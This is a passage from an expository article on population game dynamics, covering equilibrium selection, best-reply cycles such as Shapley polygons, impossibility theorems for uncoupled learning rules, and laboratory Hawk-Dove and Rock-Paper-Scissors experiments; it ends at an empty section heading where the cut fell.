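For example, suppose a safe strategy always pays 2, while a risky one pays 3 if the opponent also uses it and 0 otherwise. Risk-neutral agents choose the risky strategy only when more than 2/3 of the population uses it, so rare mistakes select the safe equilibrium. As β rises and agents become more risk-seeking, this threshold falls. Once β exceeds about 0.48, the threshold is below one half and rare mistakes select the risky equilibrium.

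Mohammadi and colleagues identify a condition under which one of two equilibria is stochastically stable for every combination of the two populations' risk attitudes, whether mistakes are equally likely or follow the logit rule. The equilibrium must give each population at least as high a payoff as the other equilibrium, and its strategies must have at least as high a worst-case payoff. For each population, one of these two payoffs must be strictly higher. Joining the marketplace meets this condition because coordinating on it gives a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and the worst-case payoff is zero for both strategies.

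### Selection by sampling

A population can settle on one equilibrium much faster when agents observe small samples of opponents. Arigapudi and colleagues restate a 2015 result by Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux for a single population in which some agents observe two opponents and the rest observe a very large number. Matching on the first strategy gives a payoff up to twice as large as matching on the second. If more than two thirds of agents observe two opponents, everyone ends up playing the first strategy, provided somebody plays it at the start.

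In the game that pays 1.5 or 1, suppose 70% of agents observe two opponents and 1% of the population uses the first strategy. That strategy's share reaches 40% after about 12 units of time, and the informed agents then start to choose it too. If only 40% of agents observed two opponents, the strategy would die out from the same 1% start.

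## What happens when no equilibrium is stable?

Every population game has an equilibrium, but in some games the only equilibrium is unstable. A population that starts near it moves away and has nowhere else to settle. In the simplest cases the population ends up repeating a cycle, and the payoffs determine the cycle's shape and timing.

### Rock-Paper-Scissors with large losses

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the population moves to the even split under best-reply dynamics when a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts. If a win instead adds 1 and a loss subtracts 2, the even split is still the only equilibrium, and every strategy has a payoff of −1/3 there.

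Let M be the payoff to the current best reply. While Rock is the best reply, the population moves towards all Rock, where Rock would meet only itself and earn 0. Payoffs are linear in the shares, so M moves towards 0 at a rate equal to its distance from 0:

dM/dt = −M.

The same holds while Paper or Scissors is the best reply, and M does not jump when the best reply changes. So M goes to 0 from every starting state except the even split. Since M is −1/3 at the even split, a population that starts close to it must move away.

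The states where M = 0 form a triangle around the equilibrium. Its corners, with shares in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors, are

(4/7, 1/7, 2/7), (2/7, 4/7, 1/7) and (1/7, 2/7, 4/7).

At the first corner Rock and Paper both earn 0, and the population turns towards Paper. The shares of Rock and Scissors then halve, which takes ln 2, or about 0.69, units of time. At the second corner Scissors earns as much as Paper, and the population turns towards Scissors. A full circuit takes about 2.08 units. If a win adds w to the payoff and a loss subtracts l, each side of the triangle takes ln(l/w), so the triangle shrinks towards the even split as l gets closer to w.

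A *Shapley polygon* is a closed path of straight segments that the best-reply dynamics repeat forever. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, named these paths after Lloyd Shapley, who found the first example in 1964.

Enough noise in players' choices prevents the cycle. Under logit choice with noise level ε, the eigenvalues at the even split have real part 1/(6ε) − 1, so the even split is stable when ε is above 1/6. When ε is below 1/6, small disturbances spiral outwards.

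### Cyclically stable sets

Gilboa and Matsui's *Social Stability and Equilibrium* gives a less symmetric example, in which a single population chooses among strategies L, C and R. The only equilibrium uses all three strategies, and every path except the one that stays there approaches a triangle. The legs of the triangle are as follows, with shares in the order L, C, R.

| From | To | Best reply | Time |
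|---|---|---|---|
| (0.16, 0.20, 0.64) | (0.04, 0.80, 0.16) | C | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| (0.04, 0.80, 0.16) | (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) | L | ln 1.6 ≈ 0.47 |
| (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) | (0.16, 0.20, 0.64) | R | ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 |

The time each leg takes can be calculated from the shares of the strategies that agents are abandoning, which shrink in proportion to e⁻ᵗ. On the first leg, the shares of L and R both fall to a quarter of what they were, so e⁻ᵗ = 1/4. The whole circuit takes ln 16, or about 2.77, units of time.

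The corners also determine how losses compare with gains. Playing L instead of C against an opponent who uses C brings a gain, and playing L instead of R against an opponent who uses R brings a loss five times as large. The ratio of loss to gain is therefore 5 for L, and it is 4 for C and 0.8 for R. The product of the three ratios is 16, which also sets the length of the circuit. In games of this kind, the equilibrium is unstable when this product is above 1, even if one strategy gains more than it loses, as R does here.

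Gilboa and Matsui wanted a prediction that would cover both such games and those where the population settles down. They call a state y *accessible* from a state x if the population can get from x to points arbitrarily close to y, however small the errors in what agents know about the current state. A *cyclically stable set* is a set of states in which every state is accessible from every other, and from which no outside state is accessible. A population that enters the set may move through all of it but will not leave. If the set contains a single state, that state is socially stable.

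Gilboa and Matsui prove that every game has at least one cyclically stable set. For any state f, let R(f) be the set of states accessible from f. If g belongs to R(f), then everything accessible from g is also accessible from f, so R(g) lies inside R(f). Since each R(f) is closed, the sets in any nested collection of them share at least one state, and Zorn's lemma then gives a set R(f) with no smaller one inside it. The whole of this minimal set is accessible from each of its states, because otherwise some state's accessible set would be smaller, so the minimal set is cyclically stable. The same argument shows that the population can reach some cyclically stable set from any starting state.

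In their example, the triangle is cyclically stable. With small errors, the population stays in a thin band around it, and the band shrinks to the triangle as the errors shrink. The triangle is accessible from the Nash equilibrium, because the slightest error starts the population spiralling outwards, but the equilibrium is not accessible from the triangle. Any cyclically stable set that contained the equilibrium would also have to contain the triangle, and the definition would then require the equilibrium to be accessible from the triangle. So no cyclically stable set contains the game's only Nash equilibrium.

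Gilboa and Matsui take this as a criticism of Nash equilibrium rather than of their own concept. That is reasonable if agents are as myopic as the model assumes, but less so if they notice the cycle and start to anticipate it.

### Shapley's game between two populations

Shapley's original example has two populations with three strategies each, arranged in a circle. Population 1 earns 1 for matching its opponent. Population 2 earns 1 for being one step ahead, by playing 2 against 1, 3 against 2, or 1 against 3. Each earns 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both populations divide evenly among the three strategies, and every strategy earns 1/3.

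Suppose both populations are moving towards strategy 1. Population 2 soon turns towards 2, population 1 follows, and population 2 moves on to 3. The pair of best replies runs through

(1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3), (3, 1)

and then starts again. Each of these pairs pays 1 to one population and 0 to the other. Let S be the sum of the two populations' best available payoffs. By the argument used for M, S moves towards 1:

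dS/dt = 1 − S.

S is only 2/3 at the equilibrium, so a path that has entered this sequence cannot approach the equilibrium. Almost every path enters the sequence, because the other three pairs give both populations a payoff of zero and both populations' best replies lead away from them.

The limit is a six-sided polygon, and one circuit takes about 2.29 units of time. At one corner, population 1 has 59% of its agents on strategy 1, 13% on strategy 2 and 28% on strategy 3. Population 2 has equal shares of about 41% on strategies 1 and 2, so population 1's best reply is about to change from strategy 1 to strategy 2.

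Shapley studied two players using fictitious play, where the same cycle slows down as the record of past rounds gets longer. Each player's run on a single strategy eventually lasts about 2.1 times as long as the previous run. The players' overall averages therefore never settle, even though each new round changes them less and less.

### Three populations

Three populations with two strategies each are enough for a cycle. In a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993, population 1 earns 1 for mismatching population 2, population 2 for mismatching population 3, and population 3 for mismatching population 1. The only equilibrium is an even split between the two strategies in each population.

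Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be the slopes of the three best-reply functions at the equilibrium. The Jacobian of the dynamics has rows

(−1, b₁, 0), (0, −1, b₂) and (b₃, 0, −1),

so each eigenvalue λ satisfies

(λ + 1)³ = b₁b₂b₃.

The eigenvalues are −1 plus the three cube roots of the product of the slopes. If each slope is −s, the product is −s³ and its cube roots are −s and s/2 ± 0.87si. The largest real part of the eigenvalues is then s/2 − 1, so the equilibrium is unstable when s is above 2. Under logit choice, s is 1/(2ε), so the even splits become unstable when the noise level ε falls below 1/4.

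With two populations, a negative product never causes instability, because the square roots of a negative number have no real part.

The difference comes from delay. When the shares oscillate steadily, each population's share lags behind its target because only some agents revise at any moment. The more it lags, the smaller its swings. With three populations, a disturbance that goes around the circle returns with its sign reversed, so it reinforces the original only if the delays add up to half a cycle, or a sixth of a cycle in each population. At that lag, each population's swing is half as large as its target's, so the disturbance grows if s is above 2. With two populations, each would have to lag by a quarter of a cycle, but a population that revises at a steady rate always lags by less than that.

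For n populations in a circle with a negative product, the threshold is s = 1/cos(π/n). It is 2 for three populations and about 1.41 for four, and it approaches 1 as n grows.

With exact best replies, the population shares in Jordan's game approach a six-sided polygon from almost every starting state. Each share swings between about 19% and 81%, and a circuit takes about 2.89 units of time. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer compared the best-reply dynamics with the replicator dynamics in this game, Shapley's game and unstable Rock-Paper-Scissors. In each game, the time averages of the replicator dynamics converge to the same polygon as the best-reply dynamics.

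### Cycles from mixed decision rules

Two populations with two strategies each cannot cycle if everyone chooses a smoothed best reply to the other population. The sum of the diagonal entries of the Jacobian is −2 at every state, so any region of the unit square shrinks in area as the states in it move. The region inside a closed cycle would have to keep the same area, because paths cannot cross the cycle. Ivar Bendixson used this argument to rule out cycles in the plane.

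The argument can fail if some agents respond to their own population. In *Learning Equilibria in Games Played by Heterogeneous Populations*, Kaniovski, Kryazhimskii and Young (1997) studied agents who see a random sample of past actions and sometimes imitate their own side instead of choosing a best reply. They found that cycles can occur no matter how rare imitation is. In *Adaptive dynamics in games played by heterogeneous populations*, Kaniovski, Kryazhimskiy and Young (2000) found the same when some agents are conformists, who do what the majority does, and others are nonconformists, who do the opposite.

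Matching pennies shows how this can happen. Suppose 5% of each population are conformists who follow their own population's majority, and the rest use exact best replies. Without the conformists, both shares would converge to one half. With them, the populations approach a cycle through

(0.5, 0.55), (0.55, 0.5), (0.5, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.5),

which takes about 0.42 units of time. When population 1's share rises past one half, its conformists switch to the new majority and carry it further than the best responders would have done. The extra push just offsets the tendency to spiral inwards.

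In this example, the distance from the midpoint to each corner equals the proportion of conformists, so a few conformists produce only a small cycle. Nonconformists shrink the cycle. If 5% are conformists and 2% are nonconformists, the corners are 0.03 from the midpoint, and if nonconformists are at least as common as conformists, the populations converge. Kaniovski and colleagues' result therefore shows that convergence depends on everyone using the same kind of rule, but small departures from that assumption need not produce large swings.

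*From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion for a single population. Conformists choose a strategy when its share exceeds a personal threshold, and nonconformists choose it when its share is below their personal threshold. Both types are best responders, with different payoffs. Imitators copy the highest earner's strategy.

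Earlier work had shown that a finite population of this kind can fluctuate forever. In one of Aghaeeyan and Ramazi's examples, people repeatedly decide whether to stay enrolled for a free flu shot. Imitators make up 69% of the population, nonconformists 19% and conformists 12%. With 100 people, enrolment can keep rising and falling, but the swings shrink as the population increases to 200 and then 400. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi prove that the continuous process always settles at an equilibrium, and that the size of the fluctuations goes to zero with probability 1 as the population grows. They conclude that large swings in real enrolment would probably have an outside cause, such as a policy change or a vaccine shortage.

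The two results are compatible because the populations have different structures. Everyone in the flu example responds to one overall share. Without imitators, that share would follow a single equation and couldn't cycle, because it would have to both rise and fall at the same value. Imitators make the proof harder, since who earns the most depends on which types of people use each strategy. In matching pennies, there are two shares, and each changes in response to the other, so they can cycle. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi's result also assumes that everyone meets everyone else, so it doesn't cover networks.

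### Stable sets of equilibria

A game can also lack a stable equilibrium without producing any cycles. Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, analyse the game in which neighbours in a network contribute to something they share. Take two neighbours whose contributions, x and y, are perfect substitutes. Each wants the total to be 1, so the best replies are 1 − y and 1 − x, and every division with x + y = 1 is an equilibrium. Under gradual adjustment,

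dx/dt = 1 − y − x and dy/dt = 1 − x − y.

The total contribution x + y returns to 1 at rate 2, but the difference x − y never changes. If the neighbours start at (0.3, 0.7) and the first raises their contribution to 0.4, they end up at (0.35, 0.65). So no single equilibrium is asymptotically stable, but the line of equilibria x + y = 1 is stable as a whole in that sense.

Such lines are common in this game. Bervoets and Faure checked every network of up to ten people for a condition that guarantees a continuum of equilibria when contributions are perfect substitutes. At least 67% of four-person networks and at least 99.5% of ten-person networks have such a continuum. An analyst who tests only isolated equilibria would conclude that many of these games have no stable outcome.

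The eigenvalue test cannot identify the stable sets, because an equilibrium on a line always has an eigenvalue of zero. Bervoets and Faure instead use a function that rises along every path outside equilibrium. A connected set of equilibria is stable exactly when each of its members is a local maximum of this function. They prove that every network has at least one stable set. One such set contains the equilibrium in which the largest possible group of people with no links between them contribute 1 each and everyone else contributes nothing.

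Suppose person 2 is linked to persons 1, 3 and 4, and persons 3 and 4 are also linked to each other. In one equilibrium, person 2 contributes 1 and the others contribute nothing. If person 2's contribution falls by 0.01, person 1 adds 0.01, and persons 3 and 4 together add another 0.01. Person 2 then wants to contribute 0.02 less than at first, and the reduction grows until the others provide everything. In the stable set, person 1 contributes 1, and persons 3 and 4 share a contribution of 1 in any proportion.

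### Stable faces

Even when the population keeps moving among strategies, we may be able to predict which ones it will use. A *face* of the state space is the set of states in which each population uses only certain strategies. Balkenborg, Hofbauer and Kuzmics (2013), in *Refined best reply correspondence and dynamics*, look for the smallest faces that are asymptotically stable. One sufficient condition is that the face's strategies are *closed under rational behaviour* (a CURB set), meaning that they include every best reply to every state in the face. Near the face, revising agents then choose only strategies in the CURB set, so the others disappear.

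In one game, two populations play matching pennies for a prize of 4 but also have a third strategy that always earns a small amount. An even mixture of the first two strategies earns more than the third against any opponent, so the third is never a best reply. The face of the state space where no agent uses the third strategy is therefore stable under best-reply dynamics. It is not stable under many imitation rules, because a population that is currently losing at matching pennies earns nothing, and the few agents using the third strategy earn more.

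Ties between best replies can make an equilibrium unstable. Suppose both populations earn 1, except that both earn 0 if population 1 uses its second strategy while population 2 uses its first. Population 1's first strategy and population 2's second are never worse than the alternatives, and from any state where both populations mix, both move straight towards them. The resulting equilibrium is still not stable, because once everyone in one population uses that strategy, the other population is indifferent and can drift away. Balkenborg and colleagues define refined best-reply dynamics, in which a revising agent who faces a tie considers only strategies that are the unique best reply throughout some region of nearby states. This rules out the drift and makes the equilibrium stable.

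In unstable Rock-Paper-Scissors and Shapley's game, the smallest stable face is the whole state space, so this approach predicts only that every strategy will remain in use. Stable faces are most useful when a cycle uses only some of the strategies.

*Equilibrium Cycle* (Walunj, Singhal and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to games where exact best replies may not exist, such as a price war in which each firm wants to undercut the other by as little as possible. Suppose demand is 10 minus the price, each unit costs 2 and staying open costs 7. Two firms undercut each other from the monopoly price of 6 down to 3, where the cheaper firm only breaks even. One then closes, the other raises its price back to 6, and the first reopens. The predicted set contains the prices from 3 to 6 and the option to close. Firms have no reason to choose anything outside this set, but at every point inside it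 at least one firm wants to change its choice.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Best-reply dynamics fail to reach equilibrium in some games. Two theorems, which make very different assumptions, limit what any rule meant to succeed in all games could achieve.

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) studies rules in which each player's adjustment can depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the payoffs of others. Such rules are called *uncoupled*, and they include best-reply, replicator and most other familiar dynamics. The theorem concerns smooth, deterministic differential equations that depend only on the current state. Hart and Mas-Colell describe particular games, surrounded by games that each have a single equilibrium, for which no uncoupled rule of this kind can meet two requirements in all the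 games close by. The requirements are that every path converges to the equilibrium and that the dynamics linearized there have only eigenvalues with negative real parts.

Their proof for Jordan's game takes only a few steps. Suppose we change population 3's payoff for using its first strategy against population 1's second from 1 to a. Population 3 is now indifferent when population 1's share is a/(1 + a), so the equilibrium moves to

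(a/(1 + a), 1/2, 1/2).

A successful rule must be at rest there. Population 1's rule does not depend on population 3's payoffs, so population 1 must also be at rest at that state in the original game. This is true for every a near 1, so population 1's velocity does not change when only its own share changes. The first diagonal entry of the Jacobian is therefore zero, and by the same argument so are the other two. The eigenvalues then sum to zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts.

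Smoothed best-reply dynamics have −1 on the diagonal, but this does not contradict the theorem, which requires exact convergence, because their rest points only approximate Nash equilibria. The theorem does not cover exact best-reply dynamics either, because they are not smooth. Even so, both processes cycle in Jordan's game when noise is low or absent.

The theorem still allows convergence under some conditions. If everyone knew all the payoffs, they could calculate the equilibrium and move straight to it. Uncoupled rules also work in some families of games, such as zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs determine the opponent's. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 whenever one exists. But this procedure searches for an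 equilibrium, and a large population is more naturally described as gradually adopting better strategies.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about all deterministic rules without memory under which later states vary continuously with the starting state, whatever the players know. A state is *chain recurrent* if a population that starts there can return to it by following the dynamics with occasional jumps, however small we require the jumps to be. In at least one game, no such rule makes the chain recurrent states exactly the Nash equilibria, which is a stricter requirement than ordinary convergence.

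In the game from Kohlberg and Mertens, the equilibria form a single loop. If the loop attracted all states in the required sense, the dynamics would continuously pull the whole state space into a thin ring around it. This is impossible because the state space has no hole, just as a disc cannot be pulled onto its rim without tearing.

Even in the game with the loop, a rule can lead every starting state to a Nash equilibrium, so the informal version of this result, that some starting states can never lead to one, is too strong. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) describe such a rule in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. It picks one equilibrium and moves everyone straight towards it, stopping if they meet another on the way. The rule fails the stricter test because a population could travel from near one point of the loop to another and then drift back along the loop through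 tiny errors. States between the two points are therefore chain recurrent without being equilibria.

The loop also depends on exact ties in payoffs. Milionis and colleagues prove that in games without such ties, some rules pass the strict test. These rules again send everyone towards a chosen equilibrium, which someone must first compute, and computer scientists know of no efficient way to do that in general. In the published version of the paper (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023), they conjecture that the impossibility result also holds for these games once computational difficulty is taken into account.

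Biggar and colleagues make this conjecture precise. They conjecture that if some rule always converged to a Nash equilibrium, and its direction of motion at each state were easy to compute, there would be an efficient algorithm for finding Nash equilibria. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. The conjecture is hard to prove because a rule could take exponentially many steps to converge even if each step were easy to compute. They have proved related results for particular kinds of rule but leave the general case open.

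Milionis and colleagues also prove a theorem about approximate equilibria, where no player could gain more than a small amount by switching. It applies to a set of games with positive measure, so it does not depend on exact ties. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, numerical results extend it to gains of up to about 0.09. But the theorem's test for a rule requires *every* approximate equilibrium to be chain recurrent. In many of these games, a rule can take every path to an exact equilibrium and fail the test only because the population does not return to the merely approximate ones. The theorem therefore does not imply that players must keep making large mistakes.

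### Predicting averages along a cycle

A population that never settles can still have predictable average behaviour. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009), in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, propose predicting it with the average state over one circuit of the Shapley polygon, which they call the TASP ("time average of the Shapley polygon").

Over a full circuit, the state x returns to where it started, so its total change is zero. Since dx/dt = b − x, the average of x must equal the average of the best reply b. Each strategy's average share is therefore the fraction of the circuit's time during which it is the best reply. In Gilboa and Matsui's example, C is the best reply for ln 4 out of ln 16 units of time, so its average share is exactly half. R's average share is about 33% and L's is about 17%.

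These averages can be close to the Nash equilibrium. In one version of Rock-Paper-Scissors from Benaïm and colleagues, the equilibrium shares are about 28%, 31% and 41%, while the averages along the cycle are 29%, 34% and 37%. Someone who looked only at average play could easily conclude the population had reached equilibrium. They offer this as an explanation for market experiments in which average prices looked like the equilibrium even though prices kept cycling.

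They also construct a game where the Nash equilibrium is far from average play over time. It adds a fourth strategy, Dumb, to a Rock-Paper-Scissors game where a win earns 1 and a loss earns −3. Dumb earns −0.1 against each of the other three and 0 against itself, while each of the others earns 0.1 against Dumb. The only Nash equilibrium has 85% of agents on Dumb and 5% on each of the others. But this equilibrium is unstable, and almost all paths lead to a cycle among Rock, Paper and Scissors. On the cycle, the best reply earns 0 and Dumb earns −0.1, so no agent switches to Dumb. The average shares over the cycle are one third each for Rock, Paper and Scissors and zero for Dumb.

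When individual players learn from experience, the prediction depends on how they weight old observations. If they weight all past rounds equally, the cycle slows down and average play never converges. Benaïm and colleagues assume instead that an observation loses a fixed fraction of its weight each round. The cycle then keeps a steady pace, and average play approaches the TASP as players forget more slowly and any noise in their choices vanishes.

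In this model, cycling also gives players a higher average payoff than equilibrium. When a win is worth 1 and a loss −2, the average payoff at equilibrium is −1/3. On the cycle, all players choose the current best reply in each round, so they nearly always draw and average about 0. When agents revise one at a time, many are still using earlier best replies, so most of this gain disappears and the average payoff over a cycle is about −0.31.

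Benaïm and colleagues prove their results for *monocyclic* games, in which each strategy beats exactly one other and the best replies form a single cycle. The game must also have an unstable equilibrium that uses every strategy. From almost all starting states, the population then converges to the same Shapley polygon, so the average is unique. Other games with four or more strategies can have several polygons, in which case the average depends on the starting state. They can also have chaotic paths that never repeat.

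Different learning rules can also imply different averages. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, average play converges to the set of *correlated equilibria*, where players may coordinate through a shared signal and none gains by ignoring it. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, so average play under this procedure converges to the Nash shares even when the TASP differs from them. In Shapley's game, the two theories do not conflict, because play along the cycle is consistent with a correlated equilibrium. Benaïm and colleagues point out that the TASP is still the more precise prediction, because many averages are usually consistent with correlated equilibrium.

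## Do people in experiments behave as the stability theory predicts?

In laboratory versions of these games, people mostly move towards the equilibria that the theory predicts are stable and away from those it predicts are unstable. But they make more mistakes than exact best-reply dynamics allow, and they can keep cycling in games where the theory predicts that play will settle down.

Early experiments usually had everyone choose at the same time, for fairly few rounds. In an experiment Daniel Friedman published in 1996, two populations played Hawk-Dove for 10 to 16 rounds and stayed close to the mixed equilibrium in 81% of cases, although the theory predicts that it is unstable. Later experiments let people switch whenever they like and update everyone's payoffs immediately, which is closer to the theory's assumption that people revise their choices at different times.

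### Hawk-Dove with one population and with two

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, ran eight sessions with students in Santa Cruz. Seven sessions had 12 students and one had 10. A Hawk earned 15 against a Dove and 0 against another Hawk. A Dove earned 9 against another Dove and 3 against a Hawk. If a share s of opponents are Hawks, a Hawk earns 6 − 9s more than a Dove, so two thirds of players are Hawks in the mixed equilibrium.

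Each session had 20 two-minute periods. The computer gave everyone a random starting strategy, which they could change as often as they wanted while watching their opponents' choices and their own earnings. In ten periods, each person played against everyone else. In the other ten, the group was split into two populations of six (five in the small session), and people played only against the other population. Participants knew that both arrangements existed but not which one applied, and their screens did not make it obvious.

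| At the end of a period | One population: predicted | One population: observed | Two populations: predicted | Two populations: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Hawks | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap in Hawk shares between the two halves of the group | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Earnings, as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |

The predicted gap of 21 points in a single population is what chance alone would produce if each person played Hawk with probability two thirds.

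With one population, the share of Hawks reached two thirds within seconds and stayed there. With two populations, the same people gradually separated, with one population playing mostly Hawk and the other mostly Dove, even though this moved half of them toward a payoff of 3 and the other half toward 15. At the end of a period, about one person in the Hawk population and one or two in the Dove population were still using the other strategy.

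The random starts also tested which population would become the Hawks. Best-reply dynamics predict that it will be the population that starts with more Hawks. The start mattered when one population began above two thirds Hawks and the other below. The roles from the previous period then returned in 17 of 19 cases when the start favoured them, but in only 9 of 20 when it favoured the opposite roles. When both populations started on the same side of two thirds, the previous roles returned in 16 of 19 cases, and which population had more Hawks had no detectable effect. People seem to have remembered the last period, whereas the agents in the model respond only to the current state.

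At any moment, only about 60% of people in the one-population periods were using the better strategy. People gain little by switching near the mixed equilibrium, so this is fairly weak evidence against the theory. If 9 of 12 people are Hawks, for example, a Hawk who switches to Dove raises their payoff only from 4.1 to 4.6. Mistakes lose more when two populations have fully specialised, since a Hawk who switches loses 6 and a Dove who switches loses 3. In the two-population periods, the share using the better strategy rose to about 80%.

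### Varying how often people meet the other population

Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, used the same payoffs to look for the point at which the mixed equilibrium loses its stability. They ran six sessions in Düsseldorf, each with two populations of 12 people. A person's payoff was k times what they earned against the other population plus (1 − k) times what they earned against their own. Every session used six values of k, in varying order, for 210 seconds each.

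The mixed equilibrium should be stable when k is below one half. With these payoffs, full specialisation is an equilibrium only when k is at least two thirds. When k is between one half and two thirds, one population should be all Hawks while the other mixes. At k = 0.6, members of the mixing population face a Hawk share of 0.6 + 0.4y, where y is the Hawk share in their own population. This equals two thirds when y is 1/6, so the gap between the two populations' Hawk shares should be 5/6, or about 0.83.

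| Weight k on the other population | Predicted gap in Hawk shares | Observed gap in the last 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.13 to 0.65, average 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.45 in one session, 0.70 to 0.95 in the others |
| 1 | 1 | average 0.93 |

The populations stayed alike or separated as the theory predicts at every value of k except 0.6. At that value, they separated clearly in three sessions but looked much as they had at lower values of k in three others. The switch to separation therefore came between 0.4 and 0.6 in some sessions and between 0.6 and 0.8 in others.

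Noise is a plausible reason for the delay. In *Perturbed Best Response Dynamics in a Hawk–Dove Game*, Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017) fitted logit choice to the same data. With these payoffs, the mixed state is stable under logit choice when

k < 1/2 + ε/(18p(1 − p)),

where ε is the noise level and p is the share of Hawks in the mixed state. The best single fit has ε at about 0.4, which puts the threshold at 0.60, almost exactly the value at which the sessions disagreed. Fitted separately, the sessions have noise levels from 0.31 to 1.2, and thresholds from 0.58 to 0.77.

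Logit choice also implies slightly fewer than two thirds Hawks in the mixed state, because mistakes pull the share towards one half. The average for k up to 0.4 was indeed lower, at 58%, but the model needs a noise level of about 2.2 to produce a shortfall that large. With that much noise, the mixed state would be stable, or very nearly so, even at k = 1, where the populations in fact separated almost completely. Noise can therefore explain the direction of both departures, but no single noise level can explain their sizes. Oprea and colleagues, using the same payoffs, found no such shortfall.

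When people met only the other population, the Hawks kept to their role more strictly than the Doves. More than 99% of the Hawk population played Hawk in five of the six sessions, while on average about 6% of the Dove population also played Hawk. Benndorf and colleagues suggest that some Doves were trying to push play towards the equilibrium that favoured them, and at k = 0.8 the two populations did swap roles several times in some sessions. But ordinary mistakes could produce the same asymmetry, because a Dove loses about half as much from a mistake as a Hawk does. Logit choice with ε at about 1.1 gives an error rate of 6% among Doves and under 1% among Hawks.

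Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) extended the design to 48 games and found that play settled further from the predicted state when the eigenvalues there were smaller in absolute value. A steady bias could explain this. If a gap u shrinks at rate r, the eigenvalue's absolute value, while the bias pushes it outwards at speed q, then du/dt = −ru + q, and the gap settles at q/r instead of zero. Halving the eigenvalue doubles the error, so an equilibrium that only narrowly passes the stability test can still be a poor prediction.

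### Cycles in Rock-Paper-Scissors

*Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) compares two games with the same Nash equilibrium of 25% Rock, 25% Paper and 50% Scissors, which yields 48. In the stable game, a draw yields 36, a win yields 30 or 60 more than a draw, and a loss yields 6 or 12 less. In the unstable game, a draw yields 60, a win yields 6 or 12 more, and a loss yields 30 or 60 less.

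They ran 11 sessions of eight people, each with 25 periods of three minutes. Participants chose by clicking on a triangle whose corners were the three strategies and whose other points were mixtures. Colours on the triangle showed what each choice would earn against the group's current average. There were four ways of moving:

- continuous slow, where a person's mixture slid towards the point they had clicked, taking ten seconds to get from corner to corner;
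- continuous instant, where it jumped there at once;
- discrete mixed, with 20 simultaneous rounds of nine seconds and any mixture allowed;
- discrete pure, with the same rounds but no mixtures.

To detect cycles, the experimenters drew a line from the Nash equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and counted how often the group's average crossed it in each direction. Their rotation index is the number of counterclockwise crossings minus the number of clockwise ones, divided by the total. Best replies run counterclockwise in both games. The index is 1 if every crossing is in that direction and near 0 if there is no consistent direction. They measured the size of the cycles by the average squared distance from the equilibrium.

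| Treatment | Rotation index, stable game | Rotation index, unstable game | Squared distance, stable game | Squared distance, unstable game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous slow | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.014 | 0.044 |
| Continuous instant | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.039 | 0.112 |
| Discrete mixed | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.048 | 0.089 |
| Discrete pure | −0.04 | 0.68 | 0.093 | 0.129 |

In every treatment, play strayed further from equilibrium in the unstable game than in the stable one. The cycles were clearest with slow adjustment, where groups playing the unstable game cycled about eight times per period and never crossed the line in the wrong direction. In another treatment, the experimenters swapped the roles of Rock and Paper so that best replies ran clockwise, and the index changed to −0.94. This change is hard to explain unless people were moving toward the current best reply.

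In the discrete pure treatment, eight people who each picked a strategy at random in the equilibrium proportions would produce an average squared distance of 0.078 without any cycling. Most of the 0.093 observed in the stable game could therefore be due to chance.

Two results do not fit exact best-reply dynamics. In the unstable game, the cycles were smaller than the predicted Shapley polygon, which has a squared distance of 0.187 from the equilibrium. In the stable game, play kept circling at a distance of about 0.1 from the equilibrium instead of spiralling in and stopping.

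Cason and colleagues attribute the persistent cycles to the size of the steps people take. Under logit choice with ε = 5, the eigenvalues at the stable game's equilibrium are about −2.2 ± 3.1i. If the group closes a fraction h of the distance to its target at each step, a disturbance shrinks only when h is below 0.3. Larger steps overshoot and keep the cycle going. Across the four treatments, distances from equilibrium are larger where steps are larger, as this explanation implies, but Cason and colleagues acknowledge that they worked out the theory after collecting the data.

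Chance may also keep a group cycling indefinitely around a stable equilibrium. *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games* (2013) reports an experiment with 300 simultaneous rounds, in which one group completed nine net cycles and another six. It compares these results with a noisy best-reply model whose average motion leads to an even split among the three moves. In a finite group, random choices repeatedly move play away from that split, and play circles in the same direction each time it returns.

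It is disputed whether play cycles in the stable game in Cason and colleagues' discrete treatments. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrects what it describes as two mathematical mistakes in the counting method, moves the line around the whole triangle, and finds significant cycles in every discrete treatment. If that is right, simultaneous choice makes cycles harder to see but doesn't remove them.

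### Nash equilibrium or the time average of the cycle?

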